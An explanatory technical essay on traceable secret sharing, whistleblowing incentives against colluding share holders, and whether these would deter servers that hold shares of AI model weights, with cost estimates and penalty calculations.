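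Without the second layer, server 3 would need only one partner to unlock its share, and two operators who trusted each other could unlock both their shares without fear. Once t servers had done this, they could combine the shares by ordinary MPC, which takes almost no hashing.

The sharing now takes n² × 128 hashes in MPC, which is 3,200 for five servers and 1.28 million for a hundred. With σ = 2⁴⁰ and a threshold of 3, a legal reconstruction would take one such machine a little over an hour, though the servers can divide the work.

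Operators who trust each other completely can still open the subshares they have in common without risk, so the security proof requires every such group to have fewer than t members. For example, if siblings run servers 3 and 5, they still need server 11, and either the siblings or server 11's operator will obtain evidence against the other.

This evidence may end up with only one party. Dziembowski and colleagues describe colluders who send everything to a fixed leader, so nobody else can inform. Planting one undercover agent among the servers in advance may therefore achieve nothing. The dealer has to persuade whoever ends up with the proof to inform, but the paper leaves the design of the necessary incentives to others.

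According to IACR, a stronger 2025 version, which Bormet developed with the original group, withstands colluders who also rely on a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. Honest servers also no longer have to compute hashes in MPC, so the dealer can choose a hash function that is especially hard to compute that way. In the 2024 scheme, a hash that slows down the colluders also slows down the sharing.

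### Channels outside the model

In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) object that colluders need not use MPC. Colluders could instead use unforeseen channels or rent a cloud computer to process homomorphically encrypted shares.

The cloud example is not very convincing, because computing trillions of hashes on encrypted data is also extremely slow. Trusted hardware is a more serious problem. Some processors have sealed areas whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and colluders could send their strings to a program there that outputs only the secret. These areas run at close to the processor's normal speed. Dziembowski and colleagues list them among the settings where massive hashing is supposed to be hard, which is true only if the legal reconstruction is too large for an ordinary processor. Honest servers would then need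 specialised hashing chips.

The strong version partly answers the objection by allowing a trusted third party. It can't allow one that receives all the strings, computes in private as fast as the chair and never informs, because that party would learn the secret and keep quiet. A sealed area of a processor may be such a party, but a smart contract is not, because it is slow and works in public.

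Gong and colleagues avoid the question by making no assumption about how servers collude. Their system uses knowledge of the secret itself as the evidence.

### Paying the first informer

In the first mechanism, a smart contract holds a deposit from every server. The first server to prove that it has information about the secret before the permitted date gets a reward, and the contract fines all the others.

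Suppose the secret is worth 100 to each server that learns it. The dealer pays a fee of 6 to every server that isn't fined, and the first server to report collusion gets a reward of 20. Once some servers have pooled their shares, each does better to report, because one that stays silent while another reports is fined. Only the first to report gets the reward and avoids the fine, and the slower of two rivals has at most an even chance of being first. If the fine is 220, the slower server can expect at most 100 + 26/2 − 220/2 = 3 from collusion, which is less than the 6 it earns by staying honest, so it won't pool its share. In general, the fine has to exceed twice the value of the secret, plus the reward, minus the fee, which is 214 here.

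The contract also has to deter false reports, and it does so in three ways.

- A server that reports wrong information pays the fine. If it can guess right half of the time, it can expect to gain at most 60 (half of 100 + 20) and to lose 110.
- A server may know something about the secret already, perhaps because it knows the dealer. The dealer therefore shares a random decoy as well and shuffles the two, so that an informer has to know which is which.
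- The dealer knows the secret and could report through a friendly server. The fees she pays must therefore add up to more than the reward.

When a public contract replaces a trusted official, the reporter reveals its own share and some information about the secret. A true report therefore discloses part of the secret to everyone, which the dealer may find almost as harmful as the collusion. If a report is false, the other servers that could have reconstructed the secret with the reporter have several weeks to refute it with a zero-knowledge proof.

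Gong and colleagues also assume that no outsider, such as a government, offers unlimited payments. A fine of 220 would not deter colluders if an outsider paid each of them 1,000.

### How innocent servers come to pay

The contract fines everyone except the informer because it can't identify the colluders. This is harmless as long as the threat of fines prevents collusion, but some servers may be malicious and indifferent to fines. Suppose servers 3 and 5 are malicious and server 11 wants profit. Server 11 pools its share with theirs and is the only one to report. It gains 126, and the contract fines servers 3 and 5 along with servers 7 and 14, which took no part in the collusion.

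No choice of payments can prevent this in a threshold scheme. Suppose servers 3, 5 and 11 collude in one case, and servers 3, 5 and 7 in another. If neither server 7 nor server 11 reports, the contract receives the same information in both cases, so it can't fine server 7 or server 11 without risking fining an innocent server. To deter collusion, it then has to make server 3 or server 5 lose money, but that server would also prefer to stay silent. Repeating the argument rules out every report, so the mechanism has nothing to act on.

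Gong and colleagues therefore change who may reconstruct the secret. In a trackable access structure, a few members of a group are enough to identify the whole group. Their example has seven servers, numbered 1 to 7, and seven groups that can recover the secret:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 7}.

Any two servers belong to exactly one group, so if servers 1 and 4 report, the third member must be server 5. An efficient scheme exists for these groups, with shares no larger than the secret.

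Rewarding the first two informers and fining the third member of their group would still be too simple. If server 1 reconstructs the secret with servers 4 and 5 and tells server 3, servers 1 and 3 might report first, and the contract would then fine server 2. Gong and colleagues use these rules instead:

- If exactly two servers report, both get the reward and the contract fines the third member of their group.
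- If three or more report, the contract looks for free riders, meaning reporters that don't form a complete group with other reporters. It fines the last free rider and rewards the other reporters.
- If there are no free riders, it fines the last reporter and rewards the others.

Suppose servers 1 and 3 are malicious and report together, hoping to harm server 2. Servers 4 and 5 can then earn rewards by reporting too, which completes the group {1, 4, 5}. Server 3 becomes the only free rider and pays the fine, while server 2 pays nothing.

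The rules also discourage a larger conspiracy. Suppose every server except server 2 has colluded, and the colluders, from fastest to slowest to report, are servers 1, 4, 5, 3, 6 and 7. Server 7 would report last, so it stays silent. Server 6 would then be last, so it stays silent too. Without them, server 3 is a free rider, so it doesn't report either. That leaves servers 1, 4 and 5. Server 5 pays the fine whether it reports last or stays silent, so it is better off not colluding with the other two.

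This deterrent works only if no server is malicious. Suppose server 1 doesn't mind paying the fine. Servers 4 and 5 can then reconstruct the secret with it, report the collusion and collect two rewards, while server 1 pays. The seven-server design therefore protects innocent servers against up to two malicious ones, but it can't prevent collusion if even one server is malicious. Reconstruction also fails if servers 1, 2 and 3 are offline, because no complete group remains, whereas a threshold of 3 among seven servers works with any four offline.

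| Who can reconstruct | Malicious servers with which collusion still doesn't pay | Malicious servers with which innocents still don't lose | Innocents at risk with one malicious server fewer than a group | Absences that can block reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 servers, groups of 3, any two fix the group | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Any 4 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 13 servers, groups of 4, any two fix the group | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

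The fines also have to be higher than Gong and colleagues suggest. When three equally fast servers collude in the seven-server design, two get a reward and one pays the fine, so each has a two-in-three chance of a reward. With the amounts used above, the fine must exceed 334 to make honesty the better choice. Their formula requires only 154, apparently because it assumes a one-in-three chance of a reward.

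Servers that hold many secrets over the years have another reason to stay silent, because reporting collusion ends a profitable partnership. If a server values each future gain at 90% of the one before, it loses future gains worth 954 by reporting, more than the reward of 20. Gong and colleagues show that their mechanism still works for a known, limited number of secrets. Their condition for an unlimited number contradicts the condition that makes a single collusion unprofitable, so no choice of payments satisfies both.

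### Whistleblowing proofs in other protocols

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of paid informers to services that use a shared key without revealing it. For example, several servers may jointly sign documents and record every request in a public log. A dishonest client could pay t of them for a signature that doesn't appear in the log. The client then holds evidence of the collusion, and can prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature on an unlogged document, without revealing the document or its own identity.

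Whether this works depends on what the log reveals:

- It works if the log shows each request and anyone can verify the answer directly, as with ordinary signatures and some public sources of random numbers.
- It is impossible if the log hides requests completely, as with anonymous credentials. A client that logged its request properly could then accuse the servers just as convincingly as one that didn't.
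- It is also impossible if verifying the answer requires a separate proof, because dishonest servers can give the client the answer and withhold the proof.

Anonymous credentials can support whistleblowing if clients give up some privacy and log a one-way image of each request. This is safe only if the requests are too varied to guess, which rules out services that handle passwords.

Kelkar and colleagues also apply their analysis to protocols in which servers obtain evidence. Besides secret sharing with snitching, these include a form of threshold decryption in which illegal decryption gives at least one colluder proof of it. In some protocols for agreeing on the state of a shared database, one server's record of the messages can identify the culprits even when more than a third of the servers are dishonest.

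### How colluders can bind one another to silence

People who have evidence of collusion may not report it. Colluders know the reward rules in advance and can set up their own smart contract, where each pays a deposit and loses it if anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and compare it to the Mafia's code of silence.

Gong and colleagues' race is vulnerable to such a contract because reports carry the sender's name. In the threshold example with a fine of 220, suppose two profit-seeking servers collude and agree to take 124 from either one that reports. If the other stays silent, reporting adds 20 to a server's gain but costs it 124. If the other reports, a server that also reports can expect 3 − 124 = −121, while one that stays silent gets 100 − 220 = −120. Silence is better in both cases, so a penalty of little more than half the official fine is enough to stop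 the two servers from racing to report.

Anonymous reports make retaliation more expensive, but the colluders can still agree to destroy everyone's deposit. Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough private deposit defeats any reward mechanism, even one that hides the informer and identifies every colluder. Designers can only raise the amount that colluders must deposit.

Their best mechanism requires each server to deposit somewhat more than it could gain from collusion. If exactly one anonymous report arrives, the informer gets all the deposits. If two or more arrive, nobody gets anything and all the deposits are lost, which prevents colluders from informing together.

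Suppose all five servers are needed to recover the secret, each would gain 100 from collusion, and each deposits 150. A lone informer collects 750, including its own deposit, for a net reward of 600. A private contract that relies only on penalties to deter informing would therefore have to take 600 from each informer.

The colluders can defeat the mechanism more cheaply by appointing one of themselves to inform and requiring it to hand over 200 of the reward, 50 to each of the others. Each of the others then breaks even, gaining 100 from the secret and 50 from the informer but losing a deposit of 150. The informer keeps 500. A private deposit of slightly more than 200 is enough to enforce this.

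If the official deposit exceeds the gain from collusion by γ, each colluder needs a private deposit of more than (t − 1)γ. When γ is $1,000, each of 1,000 colluders would have to deposit about $1 million, but each of three colluders would need just over $2,000. The mechanism therefore works much better for large groups of servers than for the small groups that companies are likely to form. The official deposit also has to cover the full gain from collusion, which may be hard to estimate for a secret without a market price.

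Kelkar and colleagues reach a better result for permanent services with occasional clients. The servers leave their official deposits in place indefinitely as a cost of running the service. A client who bought an unlogged signature could inform at any time, so the servers would have to lock up the client's private deposit forever too, which few clients would accept for one signature. This argument works only if reports are anonymous, and it doesn't extend to servers that secretly pool shares, because they have no outside client.

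Kelkar and colleagues argue that smart collusion can circumvent the positive results of Dziembowski and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues. They acknowledge that the strong snitching scheme lets colluders use a contract, but say that it covers only one way to retaliate.

### One attacker who controls t servers

All these methods depend on a conflict of interest between colluders. If one company secretly controls servers 3, 5 and 11, it can reconstruct the secret on one machine, and only its own employees could inform on it. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case and call security against it impossible. An employee could copy the snitching proof from the company's machine, but the company can limit access to one trusted person.

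Rewards don't give such an attacker a reason to confess. In the threshold version of Gong and colleagues' race, reporting through server 3 would earn the company 26 but cost it 440 in fines on its other two servers, so it stays silent. If it accepts that loss, it can still report and make the contract fine servers 7 and 14. In the seven-server design, an attacker who controls servers 1, 3, 4 and 5 can even profit by framing another server. It reconstructs the secret with servers 1, 4 and 5 but reports only through servers 1 and 3, and the contract fines server 2.

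Kelkar and colleagues' mechanism can also pay an attacker. When any three of five servers can recover the secret, the mechanism may fund the reward from all five servers' deposits, including those of honest servers. With deposits of 150 each, a company that controls three servers gets back its own 450 and takes 300 from the two honest servers, as well as learning the secret.

The dealer therefore has to find out who owns the servers before she shares anything. Separate names and contracts are weak evidence of separate owners, because one attacker can register several companies. She can also raise the threshold above the number of servers any single owner could plausibly control, but then it takes fewer missing servers to stop a legal reconstruction.

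## What these schemes would catch among servers that hold model weights

A developer who splits a model among rented servers is in Alice's position, but with a much larger secret. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB, about nine billion times as much as a 128-bit key. The servers must also compute with the weights for every word the model produces, whereas a key can sit in storage for years.

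No published work up to October 2026 appears to apply traceable secret sharing to model weights. The 2021 paper by Goyal and colleagues uses a proprietary dataset as its example, and most later work is intended for cryptographic keys. The conclusions about weights here are therefore inferences from the published definitions and theorems, and the storage sizes are calculations, not measurements.

### How servers run a model on shares

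*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems that run transformers, the networks behind most language models, under cryptographic protection. In many of these systems, the weights never leave their owner. The user and the provider run the protocol between themselves, without the user seeing the weights or the provider seeing the question, so there are no outside share holders to trace.

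A developer who does want to hand the weights to outside hosts usually chooses between two arrangements.

Each weight is split into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Each of two servers holds one of the numbers, so both servers are needed to recover the weight. *Comet* (2025) describes a model owner who splits the weights this way among servers on different clouds.

**Any two of the three servers can reconstruct the weights.** Each weight is the sum of three pieces, and each server holds two of them. For example, a weight of 6 can be split into 4, 10 and 9, which add up to 6 modulo 17. Server A holds 4 and 10, server B holds 10 and 9, and server C holds 9 and 4. Each server lacks one piece, but any two together have all three. This arrangement is usually faster, but it keeps the weights secret only if no two servers collude.

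Das and colleagues used published measurements to project what such systems would need for larger models. Their projected figures are for one token, a word or part of a word.

| System | Arrangement | Measured with 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers, and a dealer who supplies one-time keys | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB of traffic, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB of traffic, 1.4 TB of keys |
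| Puma | Three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB of traffic | 27 minutes, 21 GB of traffic |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, no dealer | 832 s, 5.6 GB of traffic | 2.3 hours, 18 GB of traffic |

An unprotected model of this size takes tens of milliseconds per token. At the projected speeds, an answer of 500 tokens would take 16 hours with SIGMA's method and more than nine days with Puma's. SIGMA's time leaves out the keys, which the servers can use only once, so the dealer would have to send new ones for every token. Each token's keys would be ten times the size of the model and take about 20 minutes to send at 9.4 gigabits per second.

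These are extrapolations, since the largest dense model run under conventional cryptographic protection in the audit had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, notes that most tests stop at the scale of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters.

Newer systems are somewhat faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports 8.9 seconds for one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 64 tokens, compared with 10.9 seconds for SIGMA on the same hardware. Each pass still uses up 134 GB of keys. The system treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's input, so keeping the weights secret would add to the work.

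Other papers report much slower speeds for models of about this size. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports just under five minutes for one token. *Comet* reports over an hour for 16 tokens on a connection of 5 gigabits per second, with communication taking more than 90% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of which method is better, because the tests differ in hardware, prompt length and security assumptions. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems.

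### A threshold of two leaves little to trace

In both arrangements, two servers are enough to recover the weights. Tracing a reconstruction box works only for coalitions smaller than the threshold, so it can catch only a lone server that offers its share for sale. Two colluding servers already have the model and can copy it onto one machine, where it runs thousands of times faster than it could on shares. The 2021 scheme doesn't help, because its theorem requires a threshold of at least 4.

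Even a lone seller is unlikely when there are only two servers. Its share is useful only to someone who has the other server's share, who must be either a thief or the other server's operator. If that operator buys it, the two have in effect pooled their shares, and the developer will see a reconstruction box only if one of them hands it over.

Another weakness of the three-server arrangement is that more than one server can hold the piece a buyer needs. Suppose a buyer has stolen server A's pieces, 4 and 10, and needs the 9. Servers B and C both hold the 9, so even an undisguised copy doesn't show which of them sold it.

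### What five of nine would change

A developer could instead use nine servers with a threshold of five. Five operators would then have to conspire to recover the weights, and tracing could in principle cover coalitions of up to four sellers.

Few systems support this many servers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most protocols for deep learning support at most four participants. Their own protocol uses Shamir shares and works with any number of servers as long as most are honest, but they tested it on image-recognition networks, not language models.

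Their protocol would also need all nine servers online, because multiplying two shared numbers doubles the degree of the polynomial from 4 to 8. So an outage at any one server would stop the service, even though five servers are enough to steal the model.

No one has published figures for how much traffic or time this would take with a language model. For each multiplication, eight servers each send a number to a coordinating server and receive one back, for a total of 16 numbers, compared with three in the usual three-server protocol. If all of Puma's traffic grew in the same proportion, the projected 21 GB per token would become about 112 GB. This is a rough estimate because steps other than multiplication scale differently. In tests on small networks, Seo and colleagues found that going from two to five parties raised the time per answer from under a second to several seconds, even without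 network delays.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the traffic by packing several numbers into each polynomial. This cut total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 in their experiments, but it also weakens secrecy. With nine servers and two weights in each polynomial, it still takes five servers to recover everything, and coalitions of up to three learn nothing, but four colluders would gain partial information about the weights.

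### Servers that deviate during inference

Most of these systems assume that servers follow the protocol. Das and colleagues counted 55 systems that make this assumption and only four that protect against servers that deviate. *Mosformer* by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) does this for three servers and hides the weights and the user's input. This protection doesn't by itself give the developer evidence against a particular server.

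According to *SMASH*, a framework presented at USENIX Security 2026, the traffic for nonlinear steps in existing protocols grows with the square of the number of servers, so going from three servers to nine would multiply that traffic by nine.

Public audits would catch a deviating server and prove its guilt, but they are far from practical for large models. For each token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 590,000 times as many multiplications as the small network on which Rivinius and colleagues tested their 2022 protocol. If the protocol's preparation grew in proportion, it would come to 1.6 petabytes per server per token. Preparation designed for large matrices would reduce this considerably, but no published test shows by how much. Covert security would require less work, though a cheater could still escape detection.

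### How large the shares would be

The size of a server's share depends mainly on whether the server only stores the weights or also computes with them. For storage, the developer can pack eight 16-bit weights into one 128-bit number. For computation, each weight needs its own number, with spare bits for the results of additions and multiplications. At 64 bits per weight, 140 GB of 16-bit weights becomes 560 GB.

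| How the servers hold the weights | Per server | All servers |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, two servers, 64-bit numbers | 560 GB | 1.12 TB |
| Computation, three servers with two pieces each | 1.12 TB | 3.36 TB |
| Computation, nine servers, 61-bit Shamir shares in 64-bit words | 560 GB | 5.04 TB |
| Computation, nine servers, 128-bit Shamir shares | 1.12 TB | 10.08 TB |
| Storage, nine servers, 2024 Shamir version with a new point for each block | 280 GB | 2.52 TB |
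| Storage, nine servers, 2024 Shamir version with one point per server | 140 GB | 1.26 TB |
| Storage, nine servers, 2021 scheme | 35.84 TB | 322.56 TB |

The doubling of share size that Hoffmann gives for the 2024 Shamir version applies to a single secret. The 140 GB consist of 8.75 billion blocks, and a server could presumably use the same secret point for all of them, adding only 16 bytes to its share. This shouldn't affect secrecy, because the points don't depend on the weights and every block gets its own random polynomial. A tracer could also find the sellers' points from any one block. But the published proof doesn't cover this shortcut, and a server whose point leaked once would lose its protection against framing for the whole model.

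The table's figure for the 2021 scheme, 256 times the size of the weights, is for the basic version. With nine servers, the version that covers sellers who combine their shares would be another five times larger, or about 179 TB per server. For a box that works perfectly, the theorem guarantees about a one in two chance of naming a seller in the basic version, and the guaranteed chance would be lower in the larger version.

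Inference and tracing also need different kinds of arithmetic. The two- and three-server systems usually compute modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, because processors do this quickly. Shamir's method divides by the differences between points, which is impossible modulo a power of two when a difference is even. Zhang and colleagues therefore use prime moduli of 31 or 61 bits, which work for Shamir's method but are too small for tracing. The evidence in the 2024 scheme is a secret point that nobody else should be able to guess. A machine that computes ten billion hashes a second could try every 31-bit point in a fifth of a second. Trying every 61-bit point would take it about seven years, but a thousand such machines would finish in under three days, and whoever ran them could then frame the server.

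Using 128-bit numbers throughout would fix this, but it would double storage and traffic and slow down arithmetic. The usual multiplication protocol would also still expose the secret points. A server that stores traceable shares but uses ordinary shares for inference can sell the ordinary ones.

### Programs that recognise a real model

The 2024 tracing method works only if the box can't distinguish made-up shares from genuine ones, but real weights are easy to recognise. Most of them lie in a narrow range around zero, and together they produce sensible text. Made-up shares produce random numbers instead. Sellers could therefore program their box to reconstruct the weights, check them, and output nothing if they look wrong. Customers with genuine shares would never notice the check, but the tracer would get no answers.

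A developer who kept a copy of every share could still find the sellers by elimination. Suppose servers 1 and 2 of the nine sell a box that needs three more shares. If the developer enters the genuine shares of servers 3, 4 and 5, the box works, which clears all three. If she enters the shares of servers 1, 3 and 4, the box fails because it has server 1's share twice and only four different shares in total. Repeating this with other groups clears everyone except the sellers. But this method doesn't give her a secret point that a judge could check, and since she has all the shares, she could have built the box herself.

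The 2021 scheme avoids this problem because its tracing method only needs the box to react differently to right and wrong shares, and a refusal counts as a reaction.

### Selling the model's answers

Many customers need only the model's replies, not its weights. Four of the nine servers could build a program that takes one more share and a prompt, runs the model internally and prints the reply. The 2024 definition doesn't cover this program, because the program never outputs the whole secret. The 2021 definition covers it in principle, since replies can reveal which of two models is inside, but the investigator would need the values the sellers submitted.

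Servers can also sell answers without leaking any shares. If all the servers agree, they can run the normal protocol on their own customers' prompts and leave these requests out of the records. They don't reconstruct the weights, and every message follows the protocol. Answering prompts this way is slow today, but no slower than the official service.

Paying such a customer to inform on the servers probably wouldn't work either. The whistleblowing proofs of Kelkar and colleagues require answers that anyone can verify directly, such as digital signatures. Nobody can verify which model wrote a paragraph of text as reliably as they can verify a signature. A separate proof of origin wouldn't help, because dishonest servers would leave it out.

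### Sharing a key instead of the weights

Encrypting the weights and sharing only the key is much more efficient. Each server stores the encrypted 140 GB file and a key share of at most a few kilobytes. The 2021 scheme seems the better choice here, provided the threshold is at least 4. In the 2024 version, a box could test each reconstructed key on a piece of the encrypted file and ignore the tracer's made-up shares.

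The difficulty comes when somebody runs the model, because inference normally needs the decrypted weights in a graphics processor's memory. Whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that common software keeps the weights in large, continuous areas of memory and reads them in a predictable order. It proposes scattering the weights across memory, which makes copying harder but leaves no evidence if somebody succeeds. *CryptoTensors* mentions commercial software that can run encrypted model files, but the software still decrypts the weights to use them.

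Tracing therefore protects the key only until the first authorised use. If host 3 decrypts the file with the other servers' help and sells the weights, the buyer's copy contains no trace of anyone's key share.

Threshold traitor tracing doesn't close this gap. Boneh and colleagues designed it for cases where t or more key holders build a decoder, a program that decrypts new messages. A model is a single file, so the holders can decrypt it once and sell the contents to customers, who never need a decoder.

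Secret sharing with snitching has a similar limit. The evidence loses its value once the servers legally open the secret, which happens on the first day if the secret is a key they need to run the model. If they instead run the model on shares, they never legally open the secret, but they must hold ordinary shares for the computation. Colluders can combine those shares without computing the trillions of hashes that would produce evidence. Snitching is better suited to a backup that nobody should open before an agreed date.

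### What a fingerprint in a leaked model shows

When a stolen model appears online, the developer can look for a watermark, a pattern she hid in the weights or in the model's behaviour. *CryptoTensors* describes watermarks as a way to verify ownership, but they don't show which servers combined their shares. Every group of five recovers the same weights with the same watermark, so a model from servers 1 to 5 looks exactly like one from servers 5 to 9.

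Identifying a leaker requires giving each recipient a differently marked copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a system for organisations that jointly monitor interference with satellite navigation, marks copies with a fingerprinting code, so it can also trace a group that averages its copies to blur the marks. But the central server has every copy, and *ZK-Trace* can't distinguish a leak by that server from a leak by the recipient. A developer in the server's position could therefore frame a recipient, which non-imputability is meant to prevent.

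A developer could in theory prepare a separately marked copy of the weights for every possible group of five servers. Nine servers form 126 such groups, and each server belongs to 70 of them, so each would store about 39 TB of shares. The service would also have to run every request within a single group, because if all nine servers held shares of a common version, any group could use them to recover the weights without a mark that identified it. Six or more colluders could still compare several versions and try to remove the marks.

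Marking is much easier when each host decrypts its own complete copy. A leaked copy then points to one host, but that host needed no accomplices to steal the model.

### Misconduct and methods compared

The table assumes that each method is in use for the arrangement it fits, and that the developer obtains whatever material the method needs.

| Misconduct | Traceable sharing | Covert security | Identifiable abort with public audit | Snitching or rewards | Fingerprint |
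|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than t servers sell stored shares | 2024 scheme: caught if the box accepts made-up shares. 2021 scheme: caught with some probability if t is at least 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A server sells the ordinary shares it uses for inference | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fewer than t servers sell a program that gives the model's answers | 2024 scheme: missed. 2021 scheme: caught with some probability if t is at least 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
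| A server deviates during inference | Missed | Caught with some probability | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| All the servers answer unrecorded requests | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| At least t servers pool their shares | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught with some probability, if a colluder informs | Shows whose model it is, not who leaked it |
| A host copies the weights after decrypting them | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught with some probability, if each host has its own marked copy |

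## Whether the risk of being traced deters

A server offered payment for its share will weigh that payment against how much it could lose and how likely the loss is. The methods described so far affect the likelihood, while the size of the loss depends on contracts, courts and deposits.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a server gains G by cheating, pays a penalty P if a judge convicts it, and cares only about its average financial result.

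Under the strongest version of covert security, the honest servers catch a cheater with probability ε, the deterrence factor, before it has learned anything. The cheater gains G with probability 1 − ε and pays P with probability ε. Cheating loses money on average if εP exceeds (1 − ε)G, so the penalty has to satisfy

P > G(1 − ε)/ε.

For a gain of $100 million and a deterrence factor of 0.75, the penalty must exceed 100 × 0.25/0.75, or about $33 million.

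A server that sells its share of a model's weights gets its money first. The developer may trace the leak later, but by then the seller has been paid and the buyer has the weights. Let p be the probability that the leak comes to light and ends in punishment. The seller gains G in any case and loses P with probability p, so the condition becomes

P > G/p.

At p = 0.1, the penalty must exceed $1 billion.

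| Probability of punishment | Penalty needed if detection prevents the gain | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $11 million | $111 million |
| 0.75 | $33 million | $133 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.1 | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01 | $9.9 billion | $10 billion |

The two penalties always differ by G, here $100 million. Catching a cheater early therefore makes a large proportional difference when detection is likely and hardly any when it is unlikely. If a court confiscates the proceeds of a sale, that loss counts towards P.

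The $100 million gain is an assumption, though others have guessed similar amounts. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but he doubts they are worth that much if freely available models are only a few months behind.

If four servers share the payment, each gains $25 million. If the tracing method identifies all four, deterring them at p = 0.1 requires a penalty of $250 million each. If it identifies only one, each server's risk averages 0.025, and the required penalty is again $1 billion.

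The cryptographers' case for tracing is strongest when the payment is small. Bob would get $100 from Trudy, so even a one in a thousand chance of punishment would make him lose on average if the penalty exceeded $100,000. Goyal and colleagues set out to end risk-free sales, and even a small risk may be enough to deter sellers at prices like Bob's. But a buyer of model weights might offer $100 million, and a small risk may not deter a seller at that price.

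### From a leak to a punishment

The probability p is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the success of the previous steps. The third value below comes from the explicit bound for the 2021 scheme, with five servers, a threshold of four and a box that works perfectly. The other values are assumptions.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The developer learns that the weights have leaked | 0.5 |
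| She obtains the reconstruction box and whatever else tracing requires | 0.5 |
| Tracing succeeds | 0.625 |
| A court or smart contract accepts the proof | 0.8 |
| The server can pay | 0.8 |
| All five | 0.1 |

Better cryptography mainly improves the third step. A method that never failed would raise p to 0.16 and lower the required penalty from $1 billion to $625 million. If the chance that the developer learns of the leak fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the required penalty would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion.

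The chance of being traced depends on what the buyer does with the model. If the buyer offers it to the public, the developer may recognise it by a watermark, such as a trained response to a secret passphrase, as Banerjee suggests. But he doubts that a state such as Russia could make money this way, because it lacks the processors to compete on price. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model and using it privately to speed up AI research. A buyer who does this never resells the weights and has as much reason as the seller to keep the theft secret.

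RAND (2024), a research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights. Many of the national-security experts among them said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The victims may have known about some of these attacks, so the interviews don't give a value for the first step, but they suggest that 0.5 is too high for a state buyer.

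A private buyer also makes the second step harder. Selling a reconstruction box to many customers leaves copies in circulation, but someone who wants one model needs to run the box only once and can then delete it.

The developer could improve her chances by posing as a buyer. If one buyer in ten worked for her, the first two steps would be certain in those cases. Then p would rise to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, and the required penalty would fall to about $770 million. Sellers would probably respond by dealing only with buyers they trust, which would hurt an anonymous collector like Trudy more than a foreign intelligence service with contacts in the industry.

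If t servers pool their shares among themselves and none of them informs on the others, the third probability is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter them.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A company worth $50 million that faces a one in ten chance of a $1 billion judgment expects to lose $5 million, not $100 million, so any payment above $5 million makes the sale worthwhile. A large company could deliberately limit its losses in the same way by putting its server in a subsidiary with few assets.

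This is awkward for the story about Bob, because a struggling company like his has the least to lose from a lawsuit.

The developer can ask for a guarantee from the parent company or for a deposit. If the money could otherwise earn 5%, a $1 billion deposit would cost each server about $50 million a year, or $450 million for nine servers. A deposit of $33 million, the amount that deters a deviation under covert security, would cost each server only about $1.7 million a year. Insurance is less suitable because insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Criminal law partly avoids the problem, since a manager can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt.

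### Hacked servers and corrupt ones

Tracing shows whose share is in the box, but not how it got there. In the 2021 scheme, nobody can forge a server's secret strings, but a hacker who breaks into the server can copy them. An operator who sold the server's share can therefore claim that somebody stole it, and can make the claim more plausible by leaving the server's software out of date.

If the developer has to prove that the server acted deliberately or carelessly, this defence will sometimes work. Suppose it cuts the chance of a conviction from 0.8 to 0.4. Then p falls to 0.05 and the penalty has to be $2 billion.

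The developer could write strict liability into the contract, so that a server pays whenever tracing leads to its share, whatever the cause. She might have trouble enforcing it, because American and English courts can refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far out of proportion to the harm, and a penalty of G/p may be many times the value of the model.

Strict liability gives companies that run servers a reason to improve their security. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year that a hacker steals its share of the secret and the developer traces it. If the penalty is $1 billion, a measure that reduced the chance to 1% would save the company $10 million a year on average, so spending $3 million on it would be worthwhile. But even then, the company could expect to lose $10 million a year without having done anything wrong. Careful companies would charge the developer for this risk or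 decline the contract, while companies that couldn't pay the penalty would have less reason to decline.

It also creates an opportunity for fraud. Non-imputability protects a server against a dealer who conspires with all the other servers, but not against one who steals the server's strings. A dishonest developer could have a hacker copy the strings, then build a box that uses them and collect the penalty. The contract could reduce this temptation by sending most of the penalty to a third party.

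A compromise would be to make a server liable unless it had passed regular inspections. RAND has studied how such rules work in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, and lists verifying compliance as one of their four foundations. Inspections can also uncover poor security before anything leaks.

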